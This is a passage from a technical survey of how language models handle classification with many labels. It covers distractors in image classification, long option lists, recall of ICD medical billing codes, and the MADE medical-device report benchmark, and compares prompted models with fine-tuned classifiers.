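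Token probabilities are also good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the right answer had the higher product of token probabilities about 76% of the time, averaged over models and datasets. The figure was 57% to 66% when confidence was based on the models' own statements in words or on how often ten answers from the same model agreed. A help desk could use such scores to pass low-confidence messages to a person, which would reduce errors without making the classifier more accurate.

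### One token per label

Replacing each name with a single symbol removes length bias, but it also lowers accuracy, by much more for some models than for others. In Cook and Song's tests with plain answers, accuracy fell by 9.0 points for Qwen3 8B and by 0.6 for Gemma 4 31B. The kind of symbol seems to matter little for a large model. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on decisions with up to 16 options, and its combined score for accuracy and calibration was 79.6 with letters and 80.5 with numbers.

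Replacing label names with shorter words does not clearly help either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense replaced "very positive" with "great" and "very negative" with "terrible", but Llama 3.1 8B did about as well with the original names when it scored each name by the product of its token probabilities. Most Banking77 labels also have no one-word substitute. For example, no single word means "balance not updated after cheque or cash deposit".

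### How much of the failure comes from reading out the answer

The readout matters a good deal in the least favourable setting, where the model gets no list of labels. Switching from products to the best alternative raised Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 by 13 points on Banking77 and about 30 on Clinic-150. But the Banking77 gain closes only about a fifth of the gap to BERT-large, which reached 93.7% accuracy after full training. That fraction is a rough estimate, because macro-F1 and accuracy are only roughly comparable.

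When the prompt lists the labels, scoring them improves accuracy little over letting the model write its answer. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) numbered the 77 intents of Banking77 in the prompt and asked for a number. Qwen3.5-4B was right 69.0% of the time when they scored the numbers and 68.5% when the model wrote one freely. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets, in which about half the examples were intent classification, and its accuracy on Banking77 rose to 76.7%. It had seen no Banking77 messages, so it can't have learned the bank's own labelling rules and must have become better at choosing from a long list of intents.

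The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B rose from 22.2% to 64.0% with the same training. Li and Wagle attribute such gains in small models partly to learning the answer format. But before this training, the model scored 21.9% when it wrote freely, nearly the same as when it was limited to valid numbers, so invalid answers explain hardly any of its errors. It usually chose the wrong valid number, perhaps partly because it had trouble connecting numbers with names. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, reached 86.0% by writing its answer, with no fine-tuning on intents and no correction of its scores.

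## Naming objects in photographs when the wrong options are plausible

Every label added to a label set is one more wrong answer that a model could give. Suppose each of $K$ distractors independently beats the right label with probability $p$. The model is right only if none of them does, so

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.005$ for every distractor, accuracy is 96% with 9 distractors and 47% with 150. But if five distractors are plausible, with $p = 0.1$ each, and the model never picks the others, accuracy is 59% whether the list has ten labels or ten thousand. A large label set could therefore be hard because of many weak distractors or a few strong ones. Photographs are useful for distinguishing these causes because ImageNet, the standard collection, has 1,000 classes, and researchers can choose which ones to offer as wrong options.

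### Random and plausible distractors

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested language models from 2024 and 2025 that accept images as well as text. They showed the models 625 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, with four options per photograph. In the easiest version, the three wrong options were random classes. In the hardest, they were classes that EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, tends to confuse with the right one. A third version used BERT to find classes with similar names. The models also had to choose from the full list of classes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

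| Model | Three random distractors | Three with similar names | Three that EVA-02 confuses | All 999 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3 | 93.1 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3 | 88.6 | 79.9 | 42.6 |

Kisel and colleagues summarise the effect of the hardest distractors as a drop of 10 to 15%, meaning percentage points, but the full range is from 9 points for GPT-4o to 19 for LLaVA-OneVision. Similar names are a less reliable source of plausible distractors. For "computer keyboard", BERT gives the plausible "typewriter keyboard", but for "lens cap" it gives "swimming cap" and "shower cap", which nobody would mistake for a lens cap in a photograph.

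With the three distractors that EVA-02 confuses with the correct class, the models made 35% to 45% as many errors as with all 999 distractors. With three random distractors, they made only 1% to 2% as many, so most of the other classes evidently cause very few errors.

The comparison with the full list isn't quite fair, because the models answered with a letter when they had four options but wrote out the class name when they had 1,000. In a larger test on 31,250 photographs, LLaVA-OneVision named something outside the list 26.8% of the time and GPT-4o 5.3%. Replacing each invalid answer with the closest valid one raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%, but GPT-4o's only from 75.4% to 76.4%. Having the list of 1,000 names helped GPT-4o, the stronger model, but hurt LLaVA-OneVision. When the models had no list and a program matched their own descriptions to the nearest class,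 GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 70.9% and LLaVA-OneVision's rose to 62.0%.

### Why the formula predicts too many errors

GPT-4o's accuracy with three random distractors implies that $p$ is about 0.0013. The formula then predicts an accuracy of 28% with 999 distractors, far below the actual 74.7%.

The formula fails because it treats the distractors as independent, although each is compared with the same correct label for the same photograph. Hardly any distractor can beat that label when the photograph is clear, but several can when it is blurred or shows an unusual example. Errors therefore cluster on the hard photographs, and once one distractor has beaten the correct label, others that also beat it add no further error.

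The two scores also allow a rough estimate of how many distractors GPT-4o ranks above the right class. Suppose it ranks the classes in the same order whatever list it sees. An error rate of 0.38% with three random distractors then means that, on average, 1.3 of the 999 wrong classes rank above the right one per photograph. GPT-4o gets three quarters of the photographs right with the full list, so for those the number must be zero. For the remaining quarter, it must average about five. GPT-4o's errors thus seem to come from a few strong distractors rather than many weak ones.

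### Corrected labels

Some of the errors came from the original labels. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel the 31,250 photographs from 625 of the classes with every ImageNet class that appeared in each. About 38% of the photographs showed more than one class and 4% showed none. After the relabeling, an answer counted as correct if it named any of the classes in the photograph.

With the best method for each model, GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, Qwen3-VL from 68.7% to 76.7%, InternVL3.5 from 64.3% to 72.6% and LLaVA-OneVision from 62.0% to 70.6%. EVA-02 stayed at about 90%, so GPT-4o's gap to it shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

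The new scoring is more lenient, since it accepts several answers for many photographs and any answer for those that show no ImageNet class, but EVA-02 was scored the same way and gained nothing. On photographs with a single class and a wrong original label, GPT-4o scored 38.3% and EVA-02 26.8%. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's labels, so it probably also learned the original annotators' habits, including their mistakes. Part of a trained classifier's lead can therefore come from learning how a particular dataset was labelled.

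The new labels have errors too. When annotators reviewed photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, they accepted its answer, alone or alongside their own, about half the time. They also left out most wild animals, which are too hard for non-experts to label. On 159 photographs of the weasel family that an expert had relabelled earlier, GPT-4o recognised every weasel and every domestic ferret but only 18% of the polecats. The domestic ferret descends from the polecat and looks almost the same, so a single distractor may be enough to cause most of these errors.

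### Concept frequency in image captions

A model can also pick a wrong option because it has learned too little about the right label. The best evidence comes from CLIP, a family of models that learn from captioned images to score how well an image matches a text. To classify a photograph, a program scores it against a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the best match. CLIP models don't generate answers, so the results may not apply to language models, which do.

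Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in datasets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. They counted an image only if both the picture and its caption contained the concept. Average accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency $f$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

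Going from 100 images to 1,000 thus adds as many points as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The trend remained when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

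*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar trend and also tests the effect of changing only a class's name. "ATM" appears ten times as often as "cash machine" in the captions of one large dataset, and CLIP was more accurate on the same photographs when the class was called "ATM".

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports only a weak link between frequency and accuracy across ImageNet classes. In one dataset of 15 million captioned images, 29 classes had fewer than ten captions each. A CLIP model trained on that dataset still reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of those classes, and 100% on one with three captions.

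To find out why, Wen and colleagues trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same images. An ordinary classifier compares each training image with all 1,000 classes, so the common classes compete with the rare ones at every step. CLIP compares each image only with the other captions in the same batch, which covered about 600 classes in their experiments. When the researchers gave the ordinary classifier a random subset of the classes at each step, it became much less biased towards common classes.

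The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The straight lines come from averaging over many concepts of similar frequency, which hides the differences between them. Wen and colleagues also saw lower average accuracy on rare classes, with a wide spread around the average. Frequency can therefore predict a model's average accuracy on rare classes while predicting its accuracy on any one of them poorly. Frequency and accuracy were also more strongly linked for bird and flower species than for ImageNet as a whole.

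The largest CLIP models failed on classes that they separated well from most others but not from a few close neighbours, and GPT-4o seems to have failed in much the same way. Many rare concepts are species that resemble other species, so rarity and plausible distractors often occur together, and none of these studies fully separates the two. Wen and colleagues suggest that rare concepts may be harder for text-generating models than for CLIP, but they did not test this.

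### Lengthening the list in text tasks

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a single text task with lists of 5 to 640 options. The models had to pick the right diagnosis for hospital patients. GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B, were right only about 2% and 9% of the time with 640. The independence formula, applied to GPT-5.4's score with 5 options, predicts 55% with 160, 30% with 320 and 9% with 640, so its predictions are again too low.

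Each diagnosis takes about 116 tokens, so 640 of them take roughly 75,000, and prompt length could cause some of the decline. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding up to 7,520 tokens of neutral text without changing the options. Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.5 points on the diagnosis task with the most padding but gained 1.5 on HotpotQA, where it had to find a relevant passage. Length therefore probably doesn't explain most of the decline up to 160 options, but the padding was far too short to test whether it does at 640.

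Whether the models chose a distractor also depended partly on its position in the list. With 160 diagnoses, 81% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 46% of Qwen3-30B's came from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. Lin and colleagues report that combining answers from several shuffled lists raised Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 57.5% to 76.5% with 160 options. However, they also report an average of 54.4% across five random seeds for the same method, model and list length, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

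In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) varied the length of the list and the difficulty of the distractors. Models had to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among correct ones. Every condition used the same 30 errors, with 1,000 random draws of distractors for each error and list length. The easy distractors were simple sentences, while the mixed ones also included longer and more complex sentences. The table shows accuracy in percent.

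| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Mixed, 4 options | Mixed, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.98 | 98.98 | 98.81 | 85.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.49 | 98.12 | 97.30 | 71.72 |
| A.X 4.0 | 97.67 | 95.13 | 88.98 | 56.59 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.90 | 79.98 | 92.57 | 21.22 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.83 | 71.44 | 81.19 | 14.01 |

A list of 100 options barely lowered the first three models' scores when the distractors were easy, but lowered them much more when the distractors were mixed. Gemini 3 Pro lost 1 point with easy distractors and 13 with mixed ones.

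The independence formula can also be too optimistic, as it is for EXAONE 4.0. Going from 4 options to 100 multiplies the number of distractors by 33. If the model still compared the right answer with each distractor as accurately as before, its error rate could rise at most 33-fold. With easy distractors, that would have raised EXAONE's error rate from 0.17% to at most 5.6%, but it rose to 28.6%, so the longer list must have made the comparisons themselves less accurate. Position bias may be part of the reason. With 100 mixed options, EXAONE chose one of the first 20 in 64% of cases and HyperCLOVA X in 71%, compared with 14% for Gemini 3 Pro.

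Lee and Son also padded the prompts with irrelevant text and concluded that prompt length was a secondary factor. Accuracy still varied with the type and position of the padding, by 13.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash with 100 mixed options and by 47.3 points for HyperCLOVA X with 100 easy options.

Other tasks show similar declines. On law exam questions in *LEXam* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.6% with 4 choices to 35.6% with 32, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 58.6% to 16%. In *CLEAR* (2026), each added distractor lowered accuracy on medical questions, even for GPT-5.2. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes an experiment in which performance clearly worsened as the list of software tools grew from 1 to 11,100, and other work in which adding similar tools lowered accuracy.

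Longer lists of options don't always hurt performance. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) reports no significant difference between 5 and 11 options for GPT-4o and Llama models on school mathematics problems. A model can solve such a problem first and then look for its answer in the list, so the wrong options have little effect. Classification rarely allows this, because a customer's message doesn't determine whether the bank labels the problem "card arrival" or "card delivery estimate".

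## Recalling medical billing codes

A model that chooses from a list in its prompt only has to recognise the right answer. A list of a thousand or so medical device codes fits in a prompt, but ICD-10-CM, which hospitals in the United States use for diagnoses, has more than 70,000 codes. At 15 tokens for each code and its description, the full list would take up more than a million tokens. Without a search tool, the model has to recall the code from its weights.

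ICD-10-CM is the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, and its codes run from general to specific. *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi, 2025) gives I25.42 as an example. Codes I00 to I99 cover diseases of the circulatory system, and I20 to I25 cover ischaemic heart diseases, in which the heart gets too little blood. I25 is the chronic form, I25.4 is an aneurysm or dissection of a coronary artery, and I25.42 is a dissection, a tear in the artery's wall.

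A tokenizer doesn't split a billing code according to what its digits mean. It might split I25.42 into "I", "25", "." and "42", which joins the 4 for "aneurysm or dissection" to the 2 for "dissection". *Multimodal Medical Code Tokenizer* (2025) similarly criticizes existing tokenizers for treating codes as isolated text and losing the relationships between them. The individual tokens are common, but the full code may rarely appear next to its description in the pretraining corpus.

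### From a description to its code

*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could recall a code from its standard description, with no patient record to interpret. The 27,320 codes came from a year of records for each coding system at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. They covered ICD-10-CM, its predecessor ICD-9-CM, and CPT, which codes procedures. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right code in December 2023, in percent.

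| System | Codes | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4, sample weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM | 7,697 | 45.9 | 28.9 | 10.7 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| ICD-10-CM | 15,950 | 33.9 | 18.2 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 75.5 |
| CPT | 3,673 | 49.8 | 31.9 | 11.4 | 2.6 | 83.5 |

For the last column, Soroush and colleagues drew 200 codes from each coding system, favouring those that the hospitals used most. The median ICD-10-CM code in the full set appeared 9 times in the records, compared with 1,735 times for the median code in the sample. GPT-4's score was more than twice as high on the sample as on the full set. The weighted sample better reflects accuracy on the codes that hospitals enter.

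In nearly every analysis, exact matches were more common for frequent codes, short codes and codes with short descriptions. Soroush and colleagues measured each association separately, but the three factors probably overlap, because a longer code usually describes a narrower condition that fewer patients have. Length could also lower accuracy by itself. If a model got the first three characters right 90% of the time and each later one right 75% of the time, it would recall 68% of four-character codes but only 28% of seven-character ones.

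### Frequency in hospitals and on the web

Soroush and colleagues think the models did better on frequent codes because those codes also appear more often in training data. However, they measured frequency in hospital records, which is only a proxy for frequency in training data. Hospital records are mostly private, so a model presumably learns codes from manuals, websites and research papers. A code that appears on thousands of bills may seldom appear in public beside its description, while the code for a rare disease may be on every web page about that disease. Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, add that clinical papers and abstracts, a common source of medical training text, typically leave codes out.

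In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) used a closer measure, how often a code and its name appear together on the web. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pythia-12B on ICD-10 and three other sets of identifiers, and found that web frequency correlated strongly with correct recall. The models also answered more consistently about popular entries when the researchers repeated a question, translated it or changed the randomness of the output. Agreement between repeated answers can therefore hint at whether a model has memorised a code.

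*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) reports that, for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, exposure to a term and its identifier in literature and databases is a better predictor of correct linking than the identifier's structure.

How often a concept appears in hospital records can be a much weaker guide to whether models will invent a code for it. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of models' codes for it that were invented was −0.04, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Soroush and colleagues measured exact matches, and a model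 can give a real code that is still the wrong one.

### How much of the classification a model holds

ICD-11, the newest edition of the classification, covers largely the same diseases as ICD-10 under new codes. In *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on both editions. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, recalled 4,007 of 12,542 codes from the international version of ICD-10, or 31.9%, but only 0.3% of 30,966 ICD-11 codes. Since the diseases are largely the same, the most likely reason for the drop is that the training data contained few texts with the new codes, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2019.

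Model size affected recall more than medical training did. MedGemma 27B, a model adapted for medicine, recalled at most 7.2% of the ICD-10 codes, and Llama 3.1 8B recalled at most 4.9%. All these models are open-weight, and the best of them dates from 2024, so the largest commercial models of 2026 may recall considerably more.

Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 30.9% with it. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that reasoning cannot make up for missing knowledge. However, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 3.1% to 17.6% when it reasoned first, so it must have stored many codes that it failed to produce when it answered directly. Some of the gain may also come from better-formatted answers, since decoding was unconstrained and malformed answers counted as wrong.

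Lunardi and colleagues also reversed the task by giving the models a code and asking for its description. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the official wording for 2,131 ICD-10 codes, but it had failed to recall 1,189 of those codes from their descriptions. They suggest this is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot go from B back to A. At least one of the 64 combinations of model, prompt and direction gave a right answer for 66.6% of the ICD-10 codes. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result shows that a single test of recall can miss much of what the models know.

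### Near misses, vague codes and invented codes

In Soroush and colleagues' test, 69% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers were real codes for something else, 13% were real codes too general for billing, and 18.5% were codes that do not exist. These invented codes made up about 12% of all its ICD-10-CM answers. On ICD-9-CM, only 2.9% of its wrong answers were invented, perhaps because the codes are shorter, so a wrong guess is more likely to match a real one.

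Many of the wrong codes were close to the correct ones. More than 86% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes had at least three correct characters in a row. Soroush and colleagues report that errors most often came after the third character, so GPT-4 tended to find the right category but get the detail wrong. In Lunardi and colleagues' test, the models' wrong ICD-10 answers were on average 3 to 5 steps from the right code in the hierarchy, out of a maximum of 14.

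Two physicians reviewed the errors in the weighted samples and judged 13% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes to be correct but too general, and another 11% to be equivalent to the right code. These shares come from only 46 errors. Models can also be too specific. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes one that chose R78.71, an abnormal level of lead in the blood, when the right code was R79.9, an unspecified abnormal finding.

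Some models seem to default to certain codes when they can't recall the right one. GPT-3.5 repeated its wrong ICD-10-CM codes 94 times on average, compared with 3.7 times for GPT-4. Nearly every model's most common wrong CPT code was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins. Soroush and colleagues found no pattern that explained which codes the models repeated.

An invented code can have the right format but stand for nothing, like Z99.999W, an example from *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026). In January 2024, Lee and Lindsey mixed fake codes into lists and asked eight models to name only the conditions with real codes. Only GPT-4 ever left out the fakes, and it did so 36% of the time. But GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 all named the broad chapters of the classification without error.

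Newer models still invent codes. Born and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for clinical records. Between 11% and 19% of the codes the models gave were not in the current US edition. The share was 19% to 55% when each distinct code was counted once, because the models repeated real codes more often than invented ones. Some of the missing codes came from older editions or other countries' editions, so not all of them were invented.

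Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used its output to build part of the answer key. This biases their accuracy figures but not the count of codes that don't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 invented 13.6% of its codes when the researchers supplied the phrases to code, and 10.9% when it picked the phrases itself and could skip those it had no code for.

Constrained decoding would rule out invented codes, but it can't supply a code the model never learned, so the model would probably replace many invented codes with real but wrong ones. Looking codes up is more promising. *Large language models as medical code selectors* reports that most models invented almost no codes when the prompt included search results.

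### Coding a whole clinical note

To code a clinical note, a model has to find every condition that needs a code and then recall the codes. One experiment in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) nearly isolates the second step. A language model could ask unlimited questions of a simulated source that had the description of every correct code but could not reveal the codes. The model's F1 was still only 44%, which the paper attributes to errors in turning descriptions into codes.

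The paper's example of such an error is M54.50 in place of M54.5. M54.50 is a real code for low back pain, one of three that replaced M54.5 in the American edition in October 2021, so the model's answer was wrong for the older records but would be right today. When a classification changes every year, a model's training data will contain several editions, and the model has to recall the code from the right one.

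Mustafa and colleagues tested 11 models, five of them reasoning models, on 1,500 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from a Boston hospital. No model exceeded an F1 of 57%, even when only a code's three-character category had to be right, and scores fell as the codes became more specific. Reasoning models scored higher on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall. For comparison, they cite agreement of up to 87% between human coders on the category of the main diagnosis.

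The test was harder than real coding in one respect, because the models couldn't see which condition had brought the patient to hospital or how one condition had led to another. To save tokens, Mustafa and colleagues had reduced each summary to a list of its medical terms, with a count for each and a note of whether the text affirmed or denied it. The comparison of reasoning models with others also gives only a rough idea of the effect of reasoning, because most of the models differed in many other ways.

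Vals AI's *MedCode*, a benchmark last updated in October 2026, allows a cleaner comparison. It has 2,755 records of hospital stays, each coded by two certified professionals. The results include ten models both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of eight and hardly changed the other two, for an average gain of 3.1 points. Claude Opus 5 leads with 63.6%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 59.1%. Newer models don't always score higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.5%, below GPT-5.1's 52.7%.

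Most errors on this benchmark were diagnoses that the model missed entirely, and even the best models did poorly when only the category had to be right. Probably few of the missed diagnoses were really misremembered codes, since Soroush and colleagues found that a misremembered code is usually still in the right category. For the strongest models, deciding which diagnoses to code now seems to be a bigger problem than remembering the codes.

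Some of these decisions depend on rules that the note doesn't contain. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* reports that models often code a symptom when the record already gives its cause. They also code suspected conditions, although outpatient coding rules allow only confirmed ones.

### What fine-tuning changes

With training, small models can learn much of the coding knowledge they lack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, prompted Qwen3-4B in four ways to code discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. Pooled across codes, its best F1 was 3.0% on all codes and 11.7% when the test covered only the 50 most frequent. Fine-tuning on coded summaries, followed by further training that rewarded correct sets of codes, raised these scores to 58.7% and 73.4%. PLM-ICD, a trained classifier, scored 59.6% and 73.5%.

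Part of the gain came from learning to give valid answers in the required format. The remaining difference was clearest on rare codes. Across all codes in the data, the fine-tuned model's macro-F1 was 21.2%, compared with 23.7% for PLM-ICD, even though the data excluded codes with fewer than ten training examples. Wang and colleagues point out that a classification head scores every code, whereas a language model has to produce each one unprompted and can leave it out.

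Researchers can also use fine-tuning to test whether the code strings themselves are a problem. *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) renamed each code with a sequence of special tokens, so that codes with similar meanings began with the same tokens. The new names for I50.21 (acute systolic heart failure) and I50.31 (acute diastolic heart failure) differ only in the last token. The new names raised F1 by 1.3 to 8.0 points in four small models, and the smaller models gained more. The models could produce only valid codes with either the old or new names, so the improvement didn't come from preventing invented codes.

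The strings may account for only part of the gain, because Cheng and colleagues also trained the models to match each new name with its description, which they didn't do for the models that used ordinary codes. At most model sizes, awkward strings therefore seem to lower a fine-tuned model's score by a few points. They may lower a prompted model's score more, since it hasn't had tens of thousands of coded records to learn the strings from.

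## Labelling medical device reports with 1,154 codes

The codes for problems with medical devices all fit in a prompt, unlike billing codes. Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) used such codes in *MADE* to compare how more than 20 models from 2024 and 2025 handle common and rare labels.

MADE consists of reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published about deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Each report has codes for what went wrong with the device and how it affected the patient. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) gives the example of an insulin pump user who went to hospital with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The code for this condition, E120501, belongs under E1205 (high blood sugar), which belongs under E12 (endocrine and nutritional problems).

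Agarwal and colleagues labelled each report with its specific codes and all the broader codes above them, so the average report has 8.8 labels, which may describe only three or four separate problems. They trained models on 298,825 reports from 2015 to 2023, chose settings on reports from the first half of 2024, and tested on 10,288 reports from July 2024 to June 2025. The FDA released all the test reports in October 2024 or later, after the knowledge cutoffs of Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The developers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 have given no official cutoff, so those models may have seen some of the test reports.

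The benchmark divides the labels into four bands by their frequency in the training reports.

| Band | Share of training reports | Training reports per label | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | over 1% | about 3,000 or more | 144 |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 to 3,000 | 481 |
| Tail | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 30 to 300 | 348 |
| Extreme tail | under 0.01% | fewer than 30 | 181 |

Rare labels in MADE also tend to be specific. Every report with a specific code counts towards the broader codes above it, so a broad code is always at least as common as any code below it. A lower score on rare labels can therefore partly reflect the difficulty of making finer distinctions.

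### The prompt and its ten examples

The prompt contains instructions, all 1,154 labels with their definitions, and ten labelled reports from the training data. A separate model, trained on medical text, picks the ten reports most similar to the new one. The language model then writes a list of codes without constrained decoding.

This is more help than a standalone classifier gets. The retriever searches nearly 300,000 labelled reports, and the labels of the reports it finds may already be a good guess for the new report. Agarwal and colleagues give no score for copying those labels, so their results don't show how much the language models add. The prompted scores are best read as scores for a language model combined with a retriever.

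### Scores on common and rare labels

The table shows macro-F1 in percent. The first model has a classification head. The second was fine-tuned to write the labels as text, and the others used the prompt.

| Model | Overall | Head | Medium | Tail | Extreme tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, classification head | 54 | 74 | 64 | 53 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned to write labels | 53 | 73 | 62 | 51 | 16 |
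| GPT-5, with reasoning | 54 | 68 | 58 | 53 | 34 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 49 | 62 | 52 | 48 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 44 | 60 | 48 | 42 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 43 | 59 | 47 | 42 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without reasoning | 8 | 28 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-5 and the trained Llama 3.1 8B tie overall because Llama's lead on the more common labels happens to offset GPT-5's lead on the rarest ones. Llama averages 6 points higher on the 625 head and medium labels, while GPT-5 averages 22 points higher on the 181 extreme-tail labels. With a different mix of common and rare labels, one model would have scored higher overall.

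Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the Jaccard score, which measures success report by report instead of label by label. It is the number of labels the model got right divided by the number that appear in either its answer or the official one. The trained Llama scored 62%. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both scored 57%, although GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 11 points lower. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.1 on rare labels matters little to someone who wants typical reports coded well, but much more to a regulator looking for an unusual fault.

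The scores on the extreme tail are the least certain. If these labels are as rare in the test reports as in the training reports, each has at most about one test report. A label with no test reports would normally count as zero for every model, which would lower every score in this band. The overall pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance, because six of the eight prompted models with reasoning scored at least 20%, while no trained model scored above 16%.

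Prompting failed almost completely for Llama 3.1 8B, which had a macro-F1 of 8% despite getting the same label list and the same kind of examples as GPT-5. Fine-tuning a model of this size with a classification head raised macro-F1 to 54%. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the head, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 50% when fine-tuned to write its labels. Larger models weren't always better at using the prompt. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B scored 29%, Qwen3-30B 22% and Llama 3.1 70B 30%. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, scored only 9%. Its Jaccard score of 7% is so low that a problem with the output seems more likely than a failure to understand the reports.

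### Why trained models miss the rarest labels

A report can have several labels, so the classification head in MADE does not make them compete for a single place. It gives each label $c$ its own yes-or-no probability:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_c \cdot h + b_c)}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's representation of the report, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the label's weights. A rare label's weights are trained with the same imbalance as a rare token's output vector. If a label has 20 training reports, those 20 push its weights towards assigning it, and the other 298,805 push against it. A model that never assigns the label is right about it more than 99.99% of the time. To do better, the model has to learn what those 20 reports have in common without using the label's name.

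*Code Like Humans* (2025) describes earlier work on medical coding which found that a label's F1 rises with the logarithm of its frequency and levels off at about 100 training examples. All 181 extreme-tail labels in MADE have far fewer examples than that. In MADE, the gains seem to continue beyond 100 examples, because the trained Llama scored 10 points higher on head labels than on medium ones, which already have at least 300 examples each. Some of that difference may come from head labels being broader.

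A trained model might be able to score higher than 12% on the extreme tail. Developers can show rare labels more often during training or use a loss function that puts more weight on difficult examples. *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (2026) applies both methods to a patent classifier. Agarwal and colleagues gave each level of the code hierarchy its own classification head. On the extreme tail, this raised the score of the smallest model they tried it on from 7% to 12% but made no difference to the largest, whose overall score fell from 53% to 48%.

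A prompted model can use the meaning of a label. If its pretraining covered ketoacidosis, it can recognise the condition in a report even if no example in the prompt has that label. This would explain why GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B beat every trained model on the extreme tail without any reasoning.

Agarwal and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the names, though. The prompt also contains definitions, and the retriever may find one of the few training reports with the rare label. Replacing the names and definitions with arbitrary symbols, while keeping the ten examples, would show how much their meaning contributes. The prompted Llama 3.1 8B scored 1% on the extreme tail, so names, definitions and similar reports are not enough for a weak model.

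### Why prompted models lose on common labels

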